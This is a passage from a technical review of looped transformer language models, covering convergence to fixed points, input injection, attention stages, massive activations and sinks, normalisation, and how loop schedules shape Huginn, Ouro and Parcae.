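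Even where the equation holds, leaving out $R$ is a major simplification, because $R$ contains all the layers. The state would settle with $A$ at 1 if the layers together subtracted half of it, and would grow with $A$ at 0.5 if the layers added back 0.7 of it. A low radius for $A$ therefore makes convergence more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The exact test for convergence near a fixed point uses the Jacobian of the whole loop, the matrix that describes how a tiny change in the state at the start of the loop affects the state at the end.

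### Settling on an answer that depends on the text

A loop without injection can also lose information about its input, as the toy block shows. If the block only halves its number, it settles at 0 from every starting point. If it also adds the input in every loop, it settles at twice the input, so an input of 3 leads to 6 and an input of 5 leads to 10.

*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) proves a general version of this. In a loop without injection, the fixed points are isolated from one another for almost all settings of the weights, and there are only finitely many if normalisation keeps the state bounded. The input can then only select which fixed point the loop reaches. As the state converges, the effect of a small change in the input shrinks exponentially towards zero, so training gets little signal for improving that selection. With injection, the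 fixed point itself can move as the input changes.

Labovich tested the theory on single-layer looped models that solved sudoku, chess and prefix-sum problems (running totals over a string of bits). On prefix sums, the models without injection scored zero in every configuration. Some did better on sudoku and chess, but on the harder problems none came close to the models with injection. These models are much smaller than language models and do different tasks, and the theorem concerns what happens after many loops, whereas Ouro normally runs four. Still, the theorem suggests that Ouro's lack of convergence may not be a defect at its usual depth, because if Ouro did settle completely, its final state would preserve very little of the prompt.

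A fixed point can also depend on the text without repeated injection. In *Looped Transformers with Source-Centered State Evolution*, Kim, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) compute a reference state from the input once and let the loop act only on the deviation from it. A deviation of zero stays zero, so the reference state is a fixed point by construction. They trained on 1 to 8 loops and tested at up to 48. At every depth tested, their design had lower perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) on the WikiText-103 collection of Wikipedia articles than the other looped models they tried. However, normal runs start away from the reference state, and the existence of a fixed point does not guarantee that they reach it.

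### Stability before any training

Huginn, Ouro and the retrofitted models differ in both training and design. To isolate the effect of design, Blayney and colleagues built untrained 12-layer models. They copied the placement of normalisation from each of the three designs, tested each with and without input injection, and averaged the results over five sets of random weights.

Every design was unstable without injection, but most settled at a fixed point with it, and the eigenvalues of the loop's Jacobian moved into the range where differences shrink. Ouro's arrangement of normalisation remained unstable even with injection. Blayney and colleagues don't explain why, but this result means that the missing injection may not be the only reason Ouro drifts.

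The models that normalised only the inputs to attention and to the MLP, and had no injection, did not converge, even though the direction of their state barely changed from one loop to the next. The state's length grew without limit, so each loop's addition became tiny relative to the state and barely altered its direction. These models would have looked converged if measured by cosine similarity alone.

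Results were broadly similar for blocks with other numbers of layers, although some models with injection and 16-layer blocks oscillated instead of settling. So architecture can make the state converge before any training. However, the experiment tested only stability. By Proposition 3.2, an untrained block that converges will repeat its attention pattern in every loop, but the experiment gives no reason to expect that pattern to start with mixing or end with refinement.

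### Changing the spectral radius alone

Blayney and colleagues then trained versions of the smallest Parcae design, with 140 million parameters, that differed only in the matrix $A$. In four versions, they replaced $A$ with a single number, $\rho$, set to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.0. Because $\rho$ multiplies the whole state at the start of each loop, it is the spectral radius. They also trained a standard version, which learned a separate value for each coordinate. The number of loops varied at random during training, with a mean of 8 and a maximum of 16. They then ran the trained models for up to 128 loops.

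At 1.0, the residual stream kept growing, and perplexity rose once the model ran for more loops than it had in training. In the stable models, the residual stream levelled off in size and perplexity held steady over the extra loops. To see what happened to the stages, Blayney and colleagues compared the mixing profile at loop 16, the last loop reached in training, with the profiles of all later loops. The later profiles stayed close to it through loop 128 at 0.25, but drifted far from it at 1.0.

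This is the best evidence that stability keeps the stages constant, because Blayney and colleagues set the radius themselves and changed almost nothing else in the design or training. It bears on whether the stages persist, not on how they arise, because the comparison is with the same model's profile at loop 16. The models are also small.

The number $\rho$ controls stability and also sets how much of the old state each loop receives. The table shows how much of a state would remain after several loops if this direct route were the only one. The percentages are rough guides for the matrices in the trained models.

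| Spectral radius | Where it occurs | Left after 4 loops | Left after 16 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Lowest setting in the experiment | 0.4% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.48 | Retrofitted Llama | 5% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.75 | A middle setting in the experiment | 32% | 1% |
| 0.82 | Xavier initialisation, before training | 44% | 4% |
| 1.0 | Highest setting in the experiment; models without injection | 100% | 100% |

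At 0.25, each loop starts with a fresh copy of the input and only a quarter of the previous loop's final state. The loops therefore start from similar states, and it is not surprising that they look alike. At 1.0, the full results of all earlier loops remain in the state, and each new loop adds to them. The experiment cannot show whether the stages stay constant because the state has settled or because so little of it is carried from one loop to the next. A design that carried more of the old state forward and still converged would help to separate these explanations.

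### Ouro beyond its trained loops

Ouro shows the same contrast in a larger model. Its developers trained it with four loops, and within that range its stages repeat even though its state never settles. When Blayney and colleagues ran it for many more loops, individual layers kept changing their behaviour and the profile of each loop drifted away from the trained one, whereas retrofitted Llama kept its profile.

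Ouro's performance also falls with extra loops. *Depth-recurrent LM probe artifacts*, an individual developer's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, records Ouro 1.4B's accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems for 1 to 20 loops. Accuracy peaked at loop 4 and then declined steadily. By loop 20, the model gave almost no correct answers, and its text degenerated into repetition without ending. The test is informal, but Blayney and colleagues report that Ouro's own developers also found that extra loops harm the model. Huginn, by contrast, holds steady or improves beyond its trained depth.

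Drifting stages may cause the errors, but both could equally have a simpler cause, which is that after many loops Ouro's layers receive states unlike any they received in training. Comparing Ouro with Huginn does not isolate the effect of stability, because Huginn's training also varied the number of loops and Ouro's did not. The experiment with $\rho$ avoids that problem because all its models had the same loop schedule.

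A loop can also be useful without approaching a fixed point. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a toy model that learned to recover paths through four points using three loops. With six loops, it handled paths of 16 points perfectly, but it failed with fewer, and running more loops destroyed the answer.

Some tasks have no state to settle into. A model that simulates a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change by a fixed rule at every step, has to keep changing its state. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) calls a fixed point "the wrong target" for such a model, but finds that scaling the residual stream, a technique for stabilising loops, helps a model continue the simulation for 60 steps. Damping errors therefore seems useful even when the state should keep changing. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether settling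 helps or limits a model that has to reason. Once the state has fully settled, another loop repeats all the stages and adds nothing to the result.

### What exact sharing costs

If the best thing for a model were to do exactly the same in every loop, it would gain nothing from slightly different weights in each one. Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *How to Loop Your Transformer*, tested this with adapters, small corrections to the shared weights. In loop $\ell$, the model uses

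$$W^{(\ell)} = W + \Delta W^{(\ell)},$$

where $W$ is the shared matrix and $\Delta W^{(\ell)}$ is a correction for that loop alone. Each correction is a product of two narrow matrices, or a learned mixture of such products, so it needs few parameters. Ekbote and colleagues trained the shared weights and the adapters together from the start, in models that loop the entire stack of layers.

In models with 300 million parameters, the adapters helped only marginally with 2 loops but clearly with 4 and 8. They added 1.1 to 4.3% to the parameters outside the token embeddings, whereas doubling the number of stored layers added 51.4%. With comparable training compute, the model with twice as many layers still predicted text better. Sharing exactly the same weights across loops thus hurts performance, and hurts it more as the number of loops grows. Part of the larger gain may come from having more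 parameters, since each additional loop has its own adapter.

The experiment did not measure attention or any other sign of stages, so it does not show whether the adapters only adjust the strength of each layer's contribution, leaving the order of the stages unchanged, or let the loops take on different roles. Comparing the mixing profiles of models with and without adapters would show which. In tests with up to 32 loops, Ekbote and colleagues also found that, without adapters, the benefit of further loops levels off and can eventually reverse. This is consistent with loops increasingly repeating work already done.

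All of this applies to models with a single recurrent block. *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers* (Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà, 2025) studies models with several separate recurrent blocks of one or two layers each, a design that Blayney and colleagues contrast with their own. When a block has one layer, its fixed point is a single state, so the loop has no sequence of layers in which stages could form. But each block has its own weights, so the stages could still unfold from one block to the next, as they do across the layers of an ordinary model.

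## Do looped models trained from scratch show the stages of ordinary models?

Ouro and Parcae were trained with loops from the start, so neither could have inherited its stages from an ordinary model. Blayney and colleagues find that attention in both models repeats the same pattern in every loop, rather than following one long sequence of stages across all the virtual layers. In Parcae, the pattern closely resembles that of an ordinary model with the same design. Ouro resembles an ordinary model less closely, and its later loops include an extra step that ordinary models don't need.

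### How closely the attention patterns match

On the 256 GSM8K problems, the mixing profile of Parcae 770M has an average correlation of 0.81 with that of its feedforward control over the first eight loops. Ouro 1.4B averages 0.47 with Llama 3.2 1B over its four loops, with 0.64 in the first loop and an average of about 0.41 in the other three. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one profile that a straight-line formula could predict from the other, which is roughly 66% for Parcae, 41% for Ouro's first loop and 17% for its later ones.

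Blayney and colleagues write in their main text that Ouro closely mirrors the Llama family, but they call the match moderate in the appendix that gives the correlations. The correlations better support "moderate". The first loop probably matches best because it starts from the token embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens before any layer has run), as an ordinary model does. Each later loop starts from the previous loop's output.

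The Parcae result is more trustworthy than the Ouro result because Parcae's control differs from the looped model mainly in running a single loop, and the 18 layers in their profiles correspond one to one. Ouro and Llama differ in much more, including the tokenizer. Llama's tokenizer, unlike Ouro's, puts a beginning-of-text marker before the first word, so the token most likely to become an attention sink is a meaningless marker in Llama but part of the text in Ouro. A one-loop Ouro might well match the looped one better than Llama does.

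Parcae's one-loop control does not follow the pattern that earlier studies found in older language models. Blayney and colleagues attribute this to features that Parcae takes from nanochat, an open-source program for training small language models. These features include value embeddings, which add a learned vector for each token to the content that attention passes on. Parcae's loops share the control's unusual profile, so each loop resembles an ordinary model of the same design, but does not necessarily mix, compress and refine as Llama does. A comparison with Llama alone might therefore have suggested that Parcae lacked ordinary stages.

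One advantage of Ouro's result is that its whole profile comes from the recurrent block. Most of Parcae's profile comes from the prelude and coda, so the correlation of 0.81 could come largely from layers that never loop. Those layers learned their weights separately from the control, however, so any resemblance there is not inherited.

Sink rates repeat from loop to loop, as mixing scores do, and a smaller Parcae model with 370 million parameters shows the same repetition. The mixing curves also look much the same on 256 examples from HellaSwag, although Blayney and colleagues did not publish the correlations for that test.

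Residual entropy, which measures how evenly the state spreads over different directions, changes with depth in Parcae much as it does in the control. But in Ouro it changes considerably between loops and does not follow the ordinary pattern. Blayney and colleagues suspect that this is because Ouro normalises the residual stream after each loop, which suppresses any massive activation that has built up. Residual entropy mostly reflects massive activations, so it could vary between loops even if Ouro's layers did the same work in each loop.

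Blayney and colleagues argue that the division of labour must be robust, since it developed independently in Ouro and Parcae. But both training procedures may have encouraged it, because Ouro was trained with a loss on every loop's output and Parcae with a randomly varied number of loops.

### Where the answer appears in each loop

The tests on ARC-Easy, the school science questions, provide some evidence that the layers also do similar work, which similar attention patterns alone do not guarantee. As in ordinary models, linear probes identify the right answer most accurately from the middle of the block, while logit-lens accuracy rises towards the end. The answer is therefore easiest to extract before the state takes a form that the output layer can decode. Blayney and colleagues judge the agreement with ordinary models from the shapes of the curves and describe it as broad. The logit-lens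 result is more reliable for Ouro than for Parcae, because the lens skips Parcae's coda.

In Ouro's later loops, logit-lens accuracy starts high, falls over the early layers of the block and rises again towards the end. Blayney and colleagues attribute this to Ouro's lack of a coda. Without one, the last layer of the block has to prepare the state for the output layer, so each loop ends with a state that resembles a predicted token, and the next loop starts from that state.

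Given the text "The capital of France is", the vector at the last position starts the first loop as the embedding of "is". By the end of that loop, it may strongly favour "Paris" as the next token. In the second loop, the first layer of the block then receives a prediction of "Paris" instead of the embedding of "is". On this explanation, the early layers turn the state back into a form that the middle layers can use, and the late layers turn it into a prediction again. The first loop has no prediction to convert back because it starts from token embeddings.

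Blayney and colleagues call this repeated "detokenization", but it undoes the form of an output, whereas the stage of that name in ordinary models joins pieces of the input.

The probes work best in the middle of the block, so the fall in accuracy does not mean that Ouro loses the answer. The locations of prediction and suppression neurons also fit the explanation. Ouro has them in its recurrent block, whereas in the other looped models they tend to be in the coda, which runs only once. This supports the idea that every loop of Ouro produces a token-like state, but it is not direct evidence that the next loop undoes that state. To test this directly, researchers would have to alter the state between loops and observe how the early layers respond.

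The missing coda may not be the only cause, since Ouro's per-loop loss also rewards a readable state at the end of every loop. But even without that loss, the last layer would have the same weights in every loop, so if it learned to prepare the final output in loop 4, it would probably do something similar in loops 1 to 3.

### Do later loops refine the prediction?

Blayney and colleagues measured the entropy of the predicted distribution at every virtual layer of looped models. They found that its course within each loop resembles that of an ordinary model, but that it does not fall meaningfully from one loop to the next. Each loop therefore appears to repeat the process of forming a prediction. This is evidence against a simple account of looping in which the first loop produces a rough set of candidate tokens and later loops narrow it down, because entropy should then fall over successive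 loops.

This counts against steady narrowing, but a loop can improve a prediction without making it more certain. If a model first gives 90% probability to a wrong token and then gives 90% to the right one, with the rest spread in the same way, its entropy does not change.

Such corrections can't explain a large overall improvement unless the model's calibration also changes. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often each token comes next. Its average entropy then equals its average next-token loss, so if the loss falls, entropy must fall by the same amount. If Ouro stays well calibrated, later loops can therefore have reduced its average loss only slightly. A small average gain could still matter a lot if it were concentrated on the few tokens that decide the answer to a maths problem.

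The entropy result is most informative for Ouro because its output layer can be applied directly to the state at the end of each loop. Parcae's coda, by contrast, could make the final prediction more certain even if the readings inside the recurrent block did not change.

### Should the first and last layers be inside the loop?

If every loop of Ouro has to undo the previous loop's output and then produce a new one, it may be better to run the first and last layers only once. Blayney and colleagues suggest that such layers, called the prelude and coda, are useful because they can take over the conversion from input tokens and back to output tokens.

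If Ouro's stage boundaries fell at 20% and 85% of the depth, its opening and closing stages would take up 9 of its 24 layers, or 36 of the 96 virtual layers over four loops. Running those stages only once would free 27 virtual layers, enough for almost two more passes through the 15 middle layers. This estimate assumes that repeating the outer layers has no benefit, which may be wrong. For example, they could use the first loop's results to gather context more effectively in the second.

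Ekbote and colleagues compared the two layouts in models they trained from scratch. In their middle-looped models, roughly the first and last thirds of the layers run once. Their largest model has about 1 billion parameters and stores 16 layers in either layout. Looping the whole stack four times gives 64 virtual layers. Looping only the middle six layers four times, and running the five on each side once, gives 34. The whole-stack version therefore needs nearly twice as much computation.

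In their main comparison, Ekbote and colleagues trained models with 70 million to 500 million parameters on up to 160 tokens per parameter. They measured how well each model predicted held-out text from DCLM, a large collection of web pages. For a fixed number of stored parameters, looping the whole stack generally gave the best predictions, most consistently in larger models and with more training data. When training compute was limited, looping the middle layers gave better predictions for the compute used. At 100 million and 200 million parameters, looping the middle could also match looping the whole stack with only two loops. The overall trade-off held at 1 billion parameters, where they tested two and four loops on six collections of text.

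Repeating the outer layers improves predictions when the extra computation isn't counted, but using the same amount of computation to repeat the middle layers tends to improve them more.

*Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of looping a model, using the same amount of computation for each. Both versions stored 28 layers with 730 million parameters, ran 112 virtual layers and trained on 336 billion tokens. The whole-stack version looped all 28 layers four times. The middle-looped version had a prelude of 8 layers, a block of 12 layers looped eight times and a coda of 8 layers. Neither version had input injection in this comparison. The table gives their scores in percent, along with those of two ordinary models, one with 28 layers and one with 112 separate layers and about four times as many parameters.

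| Benchmark | Ordinary, 28 layers | Whole stack looped | Middle looped | Ordinary, 112 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 12.80 | 20.80 | 32.80 | 47.60 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 29.11 | 54.97 | 62.02 | 64.22 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 31.04 | 36.38 | 38.99 | 40.88 |
| BBH-CoT (varied reasoning tasks) | 34.42 | 45.83 | 48.30 | 55.91 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 39.86 | 46.32 | 47.27 | 54.85 |
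| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 25.21 | 28.51 | 28.60 | 38.83 |
| HumanEval+ (writing code) | 21.34 | 29.88 | 28.66 | 42.07 |

Looping the middle layers raises scores by 12 points on MATH500 and about 7 on GSM8K, but it makes almost no difference to factual recall. The loss on HumanEval+ is 2 of 164 problems, too few to mean much. The advantages on MATH500 and BBH-CoT appeared at all four training lengths that Huang and colleagues tried, but repeated runs with different random seeds are still needed to show how much the scores vary by chance.

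These results are compatible with the advantage that Ekbote and colleagues found for looping the whole stack, because the two comparisons held different things constant. With the same number of loops, the whole-stack model uses more computation. Huang and colleagues offset this by giving the middle-looped model twice as many loops, and it then did better on most of the benchmarks. This agrees with Ekbote and colleagues' finding that middle looping gives a better return on compute. The two groups also used different measures, since Ekbote and colleagues tested how well models predicted text, including written maths solutions, rather than whether they could solve the problems.

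To keep computation equal, the middle-looped model of Huang and colleagues differs from the whole-stack model in the size of its recurrent block and its number of loops, as well as in where it loops. Its better maths scores could come from looping eight times instead of four. Looping a 12-layer block eight times at the beginning or end of the model would help to isolate the effect of position.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the middle block can specialise in improving the state, while the prelude specialises in reading the input and the coda in producing the output. That would fit Ouro's U-shaped curve, but their comparison and that of Ekbote and colleagues measure performance, not stages. Neither includes mixing scores, probes or logit-lens readings that could show which work moved out of the loop.

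Greater stability is a less likely explanation. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests adding a prelude, a coda or both to two looped designs with different normalisation. In one design, the state still drifted and accuracy still fell to zero. In the other, a coda drew the final states closer together without improving performance.

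A whole-stack model can also benefit from receiving the input again. When Huang and colleagues fed the original token embeddings into every loop of their whole-stack model, its scores rose on eight of ten benchmarks. It gained 4.5 points on MBPP+, a coding test, but lost 1.6 points on MATH500. Ekbote and colleagues found that adding the current token's embedding at every loop improved text prediction in a whole-stack model with 200 million parameters. We would expect these gains if later loops cannot easily recover the input from a state shaped for output, but easier access to the prompt could help for other reasons.

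Huang and colleagues looked inside one group of models, whose layers contain 25 alternative MLPs, called experts. A small router in each layer chooses two for each token. In a middle-looped model of this kind, the choice of experts varied from loop to loop. Forcing loops 2 to 8 to use the experts chosen in loop 1 lowered accuracy on all six tasks tested. So a layer in such a model can do useful work in a later loop that it did not do in the first. A mixing score would not show this change if attention spread equally widely in both loops.

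## Why does Huginn lack these stages?

Huginn's state settles, so its attention pattern repeats in every loop, but the pattern is unlike an ordinary model's. Over the first eight loops, its mixing profile has an average correlation of −0.24 with that of Llama 3.2 1B, and Blayney and colleagues know of no ordinary model with a similar profile. They attribute this to Huginn's normalisation, which rescales the residual stream after every addition and so prevents the massive activations that separate the stages in ordinary models. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence so far doesn't establish it.

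### The pattern that Huginn repeats

The correlation's minus sign means little because Huginn's profile has only eight values. With so few, a correlation would have to exceed roughly 0.71 in either direction before chance became an unlikely explanation. So Huginn's profile does not match Llama's, but there is no sign that it follows the opposite pattern. Half of the values also come from layers that never loop, so part of the mismatch may be unrelated to looping. Residual entropy also shows no recognisable stages in Huginn.

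Extra loops still make Huginn's state more useful. On ARC-Easy, the accuracy of linear probes rises steeply over roughly the first ten loops and then levels off. Those ten loops of four layers, or 40 virtual layers, do not seem to form a single long sequence of stages. That would require each layer's attention to change over the loops, but the mixing scores and sink rates do not change much.

The model's own answers improve in a similar way. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced Huginn, reports an ARC-Easy accuracy of 35% with one loop, 57% with four, 66% with eight and 70% with 32. The number of useful loops depends on the prompt. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, accuracy stopped rising after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained no solved examples, after about 20 with one example, and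 after about 32 with 25 to 50 examples. Huginn therefore does not need a fixed ten loops to form a representation.

### Reading the states inside the loop

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave Huginn short arithmetic problems such as (9 + 8) × 2 and instructed it to give only the answer. They ran 16 loops and decoded the state after every virtual layer with two methods, the logit lens and a "coda lens", which passes the state through Huginn's coda before the output layer.

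Logit-lens predictions improve gradually with depth in an ordinary model, but in Huginn the rank of the model's final prediction swung widely within every loop. With the logit lens, this token mostly ranked high after the first three layers of the block and far down the list after the fourth. The pattern reversed with the coda lens, where the token ranked best after the fourth layer. For example, one state from the fourth layer produced "friendships" and "impulse" through the logit lens, but "6", "5" and "1" through the coda lens.

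Huginn's layers therefore have different roles, which they repeat in every loop. But each loop ends in a state that the output layer cannot decode directly, whereas Ouro's loops end close to a prediction. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer's output is unusual because it has to serve both the next loop and the coda. But this can't explain Huginn's attention pattern, since Parcae and Retrofitted Llama also have codas and their profiles match those of their controls.

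Lu and colleagues also checked whether successive loops carry out successive steps of a calculation. If they do, then for 2 × 3 + 1 the intermediate result 6 should rise in the rankings before the answer 7. On 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly, both results rose together in the first few loops, generally with the final answer ahead. In most examples their order reversed at around loop 6, which might mean that the model revises its answer. When the model could not write out its reasoning, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of harder problems, rose only from 3.1% with 4 loops to 4.9% with 32. Lu and colleagues caution that their lenses could miss subtler or more distributed steps.

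### How a massive activation stops mixing

The explanation for Huginn relies on a mechanism that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe, in which one token's enormous vector controls what most attention heads do. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces several of its steps in more detail in Llama and Qwen models.

It starts with the first token, which can attend only to itself. Attention therefore just multiplies its vector by fixed matrices, whatever text follows, and this turns the vector towards a direction to which one or two early MLPs respond very strongly. If $h$ is the normalised vector and $s$ is that direction, the MLP's output in a few coordinates is approximately

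$$\lambda\,(s\cdot h)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ is very large. For most tokens $s \cdot h$ is close to zero and nothing unusual happens, but for the first token the result is a massive activation. Its identity hardly matters. In each of seven models, over 98% of the vocabulary produced a massive activation when placed first.

Later layers only add to the residual stream, and their additions to these coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the massive activation persists. It also compresses the state. If the leading direction holds a share $p$ of the total squared length and there are $r$ directions in all, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues show that

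$$H(X) \le -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)+(1-p)\log(r-1).$$

If the first token's vector in a 1,000-token text is 100 times as long as each of the others, residual entropy can be at most 13% of its maximum. If it is 1,000 times as long, the limit is 0.2%.

Normalisation shrinks the first token's vector to an ordinary size before attention uses it. The resulting vector has a few large coordinates and almost nothing in the others, and it is nearly the same in every text. Many heads learn to give this constant vector a high score by default, which makes the first token an attention sink and stops the mixing. Near the end of the model, one or a few layers add similar values with the opposite sign, which cancels the massive activation.

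The size of the first token's vector is more closely linked to compression than to sinks. Across the models that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues studied, changes in its size had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in residual entropy and 0.58 with changes in the sink rate, although one unusual model, Llama 3 8B, distorts these averages. Compression follows mathematically once one vector is long enough. A sink also requires the heads to learn to use that vector, and they might learn to form sinks in some other way.

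### What Huginn's normalisation prevents

The difference in design is small on paper. Retrofitted Llama normalises only the inputs to attention and the MLP. Huginn also normalises each sum, so with $n$ for normalisation its attention step is

$$n\big(X+\mathrm{Attn}(n(X))\big),$$

and the MLP step differs in the same way. Huginn's outer $n$ returns every token's vector to roughly the same length. This happens eight times in the four layers of each loop, and once more at the end.

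If all the vectors in a text of 1,000 tokens have the same length, the first one holds 0.1% of the total squared length. The theorem of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues then guarantees only that the leading direction holds at least 0.1%, which is the minimum possible in any case. A single token could no longer compress the state, though many tokens pointing in similar directions still could. Blayney and colleagues confirmed by measurement that Huginn's residual stream lacks the large changes in size that appear in models with stages.

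It is less clear that this normalisation prevents sinks, because attention uses a normalised vector in both designs. If the first token had the same few dominant coordinates in Huginn as in Llama, a head could single it out just as easily. But that vector is harder to preserve from layer to layer in Huginn. Suppose a layer adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to the first token's vector. This turns the first token's vector by about half a degree if its length is 1,000, but by 45 degrees if normalisation has cut its length to 10. One early layer can therefore set up a sink that lasts for most of an ordinary model, whereas in Huginn later layers would have to keep renewing it.

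Huginn does seem to have some sinks. On the maths problem where its orbit was widest, the share of heads acting as sinks varied between loops, so some heads must have acted as sinks in at least one loop.

### Removing massive activations after training, and before it

Blayney and colleagues tested their explanation on Retrofitted Llama, which has both massive activations and ordinary stages. They zeroed the output of the second layer's MLP, which creates the massive activations. The stages then no longer resembled those of the ordinary model. Blayney and colleagues take this to suggest that looped models need massive activations for stages to emerge.

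Removing massive activations from retrofitted Llama shows that this trained model needs them to keep its stages, but it does not show how stages emerge. The model was trained with massive activations present, first as an ordinary model and then as a looped one, so its heads had learned to rely on them. A model that never had them might have learned to form stages differently.

The intervention was also broader than a similar test on Llama 3 8B by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues. It removed the MLP's contribution to every token, while theirs removed only the contribution to the first token. Zeroing an MLP that creates no massive activations would show how much of the disruption comes from losing any early MLP.

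Sun and colleagues ran the more informative kind of test, though on ordinary models. They trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, changing only the normalisation. The table gives each model's largest activation, the share of its attention heads that act as sinks, and its perplexity (lower is better).

| What the model normalises | Largest activation | Sinks | Perplexity |
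|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs of attention and MLP (the usual design) | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Inputs and outputs of attention and MLP | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Queries and keys, and outputs of attention and MLP | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| Nothing; a function limits each coordinate separately | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

Massive activations shrank by 86 to 98%, but the sinks remained. In the model that limits each coordinate separately, sinks were even more common, and the first token was still the sink. In the test on Llama 3 8B, however, removing the massive activation after training eliminated the sinks. Massive activations therefore seem to be one way for a model to build sinks, and a model that learns to build them this way seems to become dependent on massive activations.

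This weakens the explanation for Huginn but does not refute it. Unlike Huginn, none of these models rescales the residual stream itself. A single sink percentage for a whole model also does not show whether its layers still mix, compress and refine in the usual order.

### Ouro, normalised once per loop

Ouro falls between the two designs. Its layers normalise in the same way as those of the model in the table's second row, so the residual stream can grow over all 24 layers of the block before Ouro rescales it at the end of the loop. Ouro's mixing profile is moderately close to Llama's, but its residual entropy doesn't follow the usual course or repeat from loop to loop.

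Ouro has the ordinary mixing pattern without the ordinary compression, which suggests that the mixing doesn't depend on the compression. This fits the finding that sinks can survive when massive activations shrink. Blayney and colleagues suspect that the normalisation at the end of each loop is the cause, and it could explain why Ouro's entropy departs from the ordinary course. It doesn't fully explain why the entropy differs between loops, since the same normalisation follows each one. The continuing drift of Ouro's state may account for the rest.

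### Which comparison would settle it

Huginn differs from Llama 3.2 1B in much more than normalisation, but some of the differences are unlikely to explain why it lacks stages. Its four-layer recurrent block is probably not too short, since small looped models with four-layer blocks do show stages. It also had a token that could serve as a sink, because its training texts began with a marker. The size of its attention heads, 96 dimensions, is an unlikely explanation too, since Sun and colleagues found sinks in 38% of heads with 64 dimensions and 46% of heads with 128.

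Training is harder to rule out as the cause. Huginn's training data contained an unusually large share of code and mathematics. Its developers also lowered the peak learning rate for the final run, and Sun and colleagues found that cutting the learning rate to a quarter of its value reduced the share of sinks from 46% to 19%. The loop schedule could matter too.

Geiping and colleagues trained a better control than Llama, a version of Huginn that passes through the block only once. It had the same design, setup and data, and was trained for 180 billion tokens. They also evaluated Huginn at that point in its training. If the single-pass model had the same unusual mixing profile as Huginn, looping would not be needed to explain it. Ordinary stages would instead rule out normalisation alone as the cause. The comparison could not separate the effects of normalisation and data, because the two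 models share both.

That would take a version of Huginn without normalisation of the residual stream, which may be hard to train. In an earlier full-scale attempt, Geiping and colleagues normalised only the inputs to attention and the MLP. The model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, and its perplexity was the same with 1 loop as with 32. They fixed this by restoring the normalisation and lowering the learning rate together, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. Still, this result counts against the suggestion by Blayney and colleagues that normalising the residual stream can be counterproductive, because at Huginn's scale the normalisation may have made the loops useful.

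Parcae is an easier starting point because it already trains stably without normalising the residual stream. Researchers could train four small Parcae models on the same data, with or without Huginn's normalisation and with one loop or several. If only the two models with Huginn's normalisation lacked the stages, the normalisation would be responsible, regardless of looping. If only the model with both that normalisation and several loops lacked them, the combination would be responsible. If all four had the stages, the cause would more likely be Huginn's data, optimisation or size.

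## How do the loop schedule and the placing of the loss shape what each loop does?

A looped model is most like an ordinary model when it runs a single loop, because the text then passes only once through the prelude, the recurrent block and the coda (or, in Ouro, through the whole stack). If the model is trained to predict well after one loop, that loop has to learn to do all the work of an ordinary model. Later loops use the same weights, so they may repeat much of that work.

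Developers can create this pressure by running some training examples with only one loop, or by applying the loss after early loops as well as after the last. Parcae's schedule includes a few single-loop examples, and Ouro's loss applies after every loop. Huginn's training has almost no single-loop examples or early-loop losses, and it is the only one of the three models without ordinary stages. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't establish that the pressure is the reason, but the training recipes do show how large it was in each.

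### How much of the training falls on a single loop

Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn with a random number of loops and applied the loss only to the final output. They drew each number from a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts, whose average also varied at random, and then added one. The mean was about 32, but most runs were shorter and a few were much longer. Under this scheme, a single loop comes up about once in 80,000 draws. Prairie and colleagues instead describe the sampler as adding a fixed eight to a random number, which would mean that every run had at least nine loops. Under either description, Huginn was almost never trained to predict after one loop, which fits its low accuracy on ARC-Easy with one loop.

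Huginn's training also used truncated backpropagation. Backpropagation traces the error backwards through the computation to find how each weight should change. To limit memory use, Geiping and colleagues traced it through only the last eight loops, so in a run of 32 loops the first 24 received no direct correction. By their formulas, the error reaches the first loop in only 1 to 2% of runs. The block's weights still change in every run, because all the loops share them. Huginn's behaviour in its first loop is therefore mostly a by-product of corrections made for much later loops.

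Parcae's schedule is simpler. Prairie and colleagues draw the number of loops, $T$, for each sequence from an ordinary Poisson distribution, and trace the error through half the mean number of loops. With their usual mean of 8, the share of sequences that run a single loop is

$$P(T=1) = 8e^{-8} \approx 0.27\%,$$

or about one in 370. Their published procedure uses the drawn number as it stands, so this figure applies to it directly. A draw of zero, which would skip the recurrent block altogether, has a probability of 0.03%. If the code runs one loop in those cases, the single-loop share rises to 0.30%. About 10% of sequences run for four loops or fewer, and in these the error reaches the first loop.

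In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Ouro with the same number of loops for every example, and the output layer makes a prediction after each loop. They began with eight loops but cut the number to four after 3 trillion of the 7.7 trillion training tokens, because the loss showed sudden spikes.

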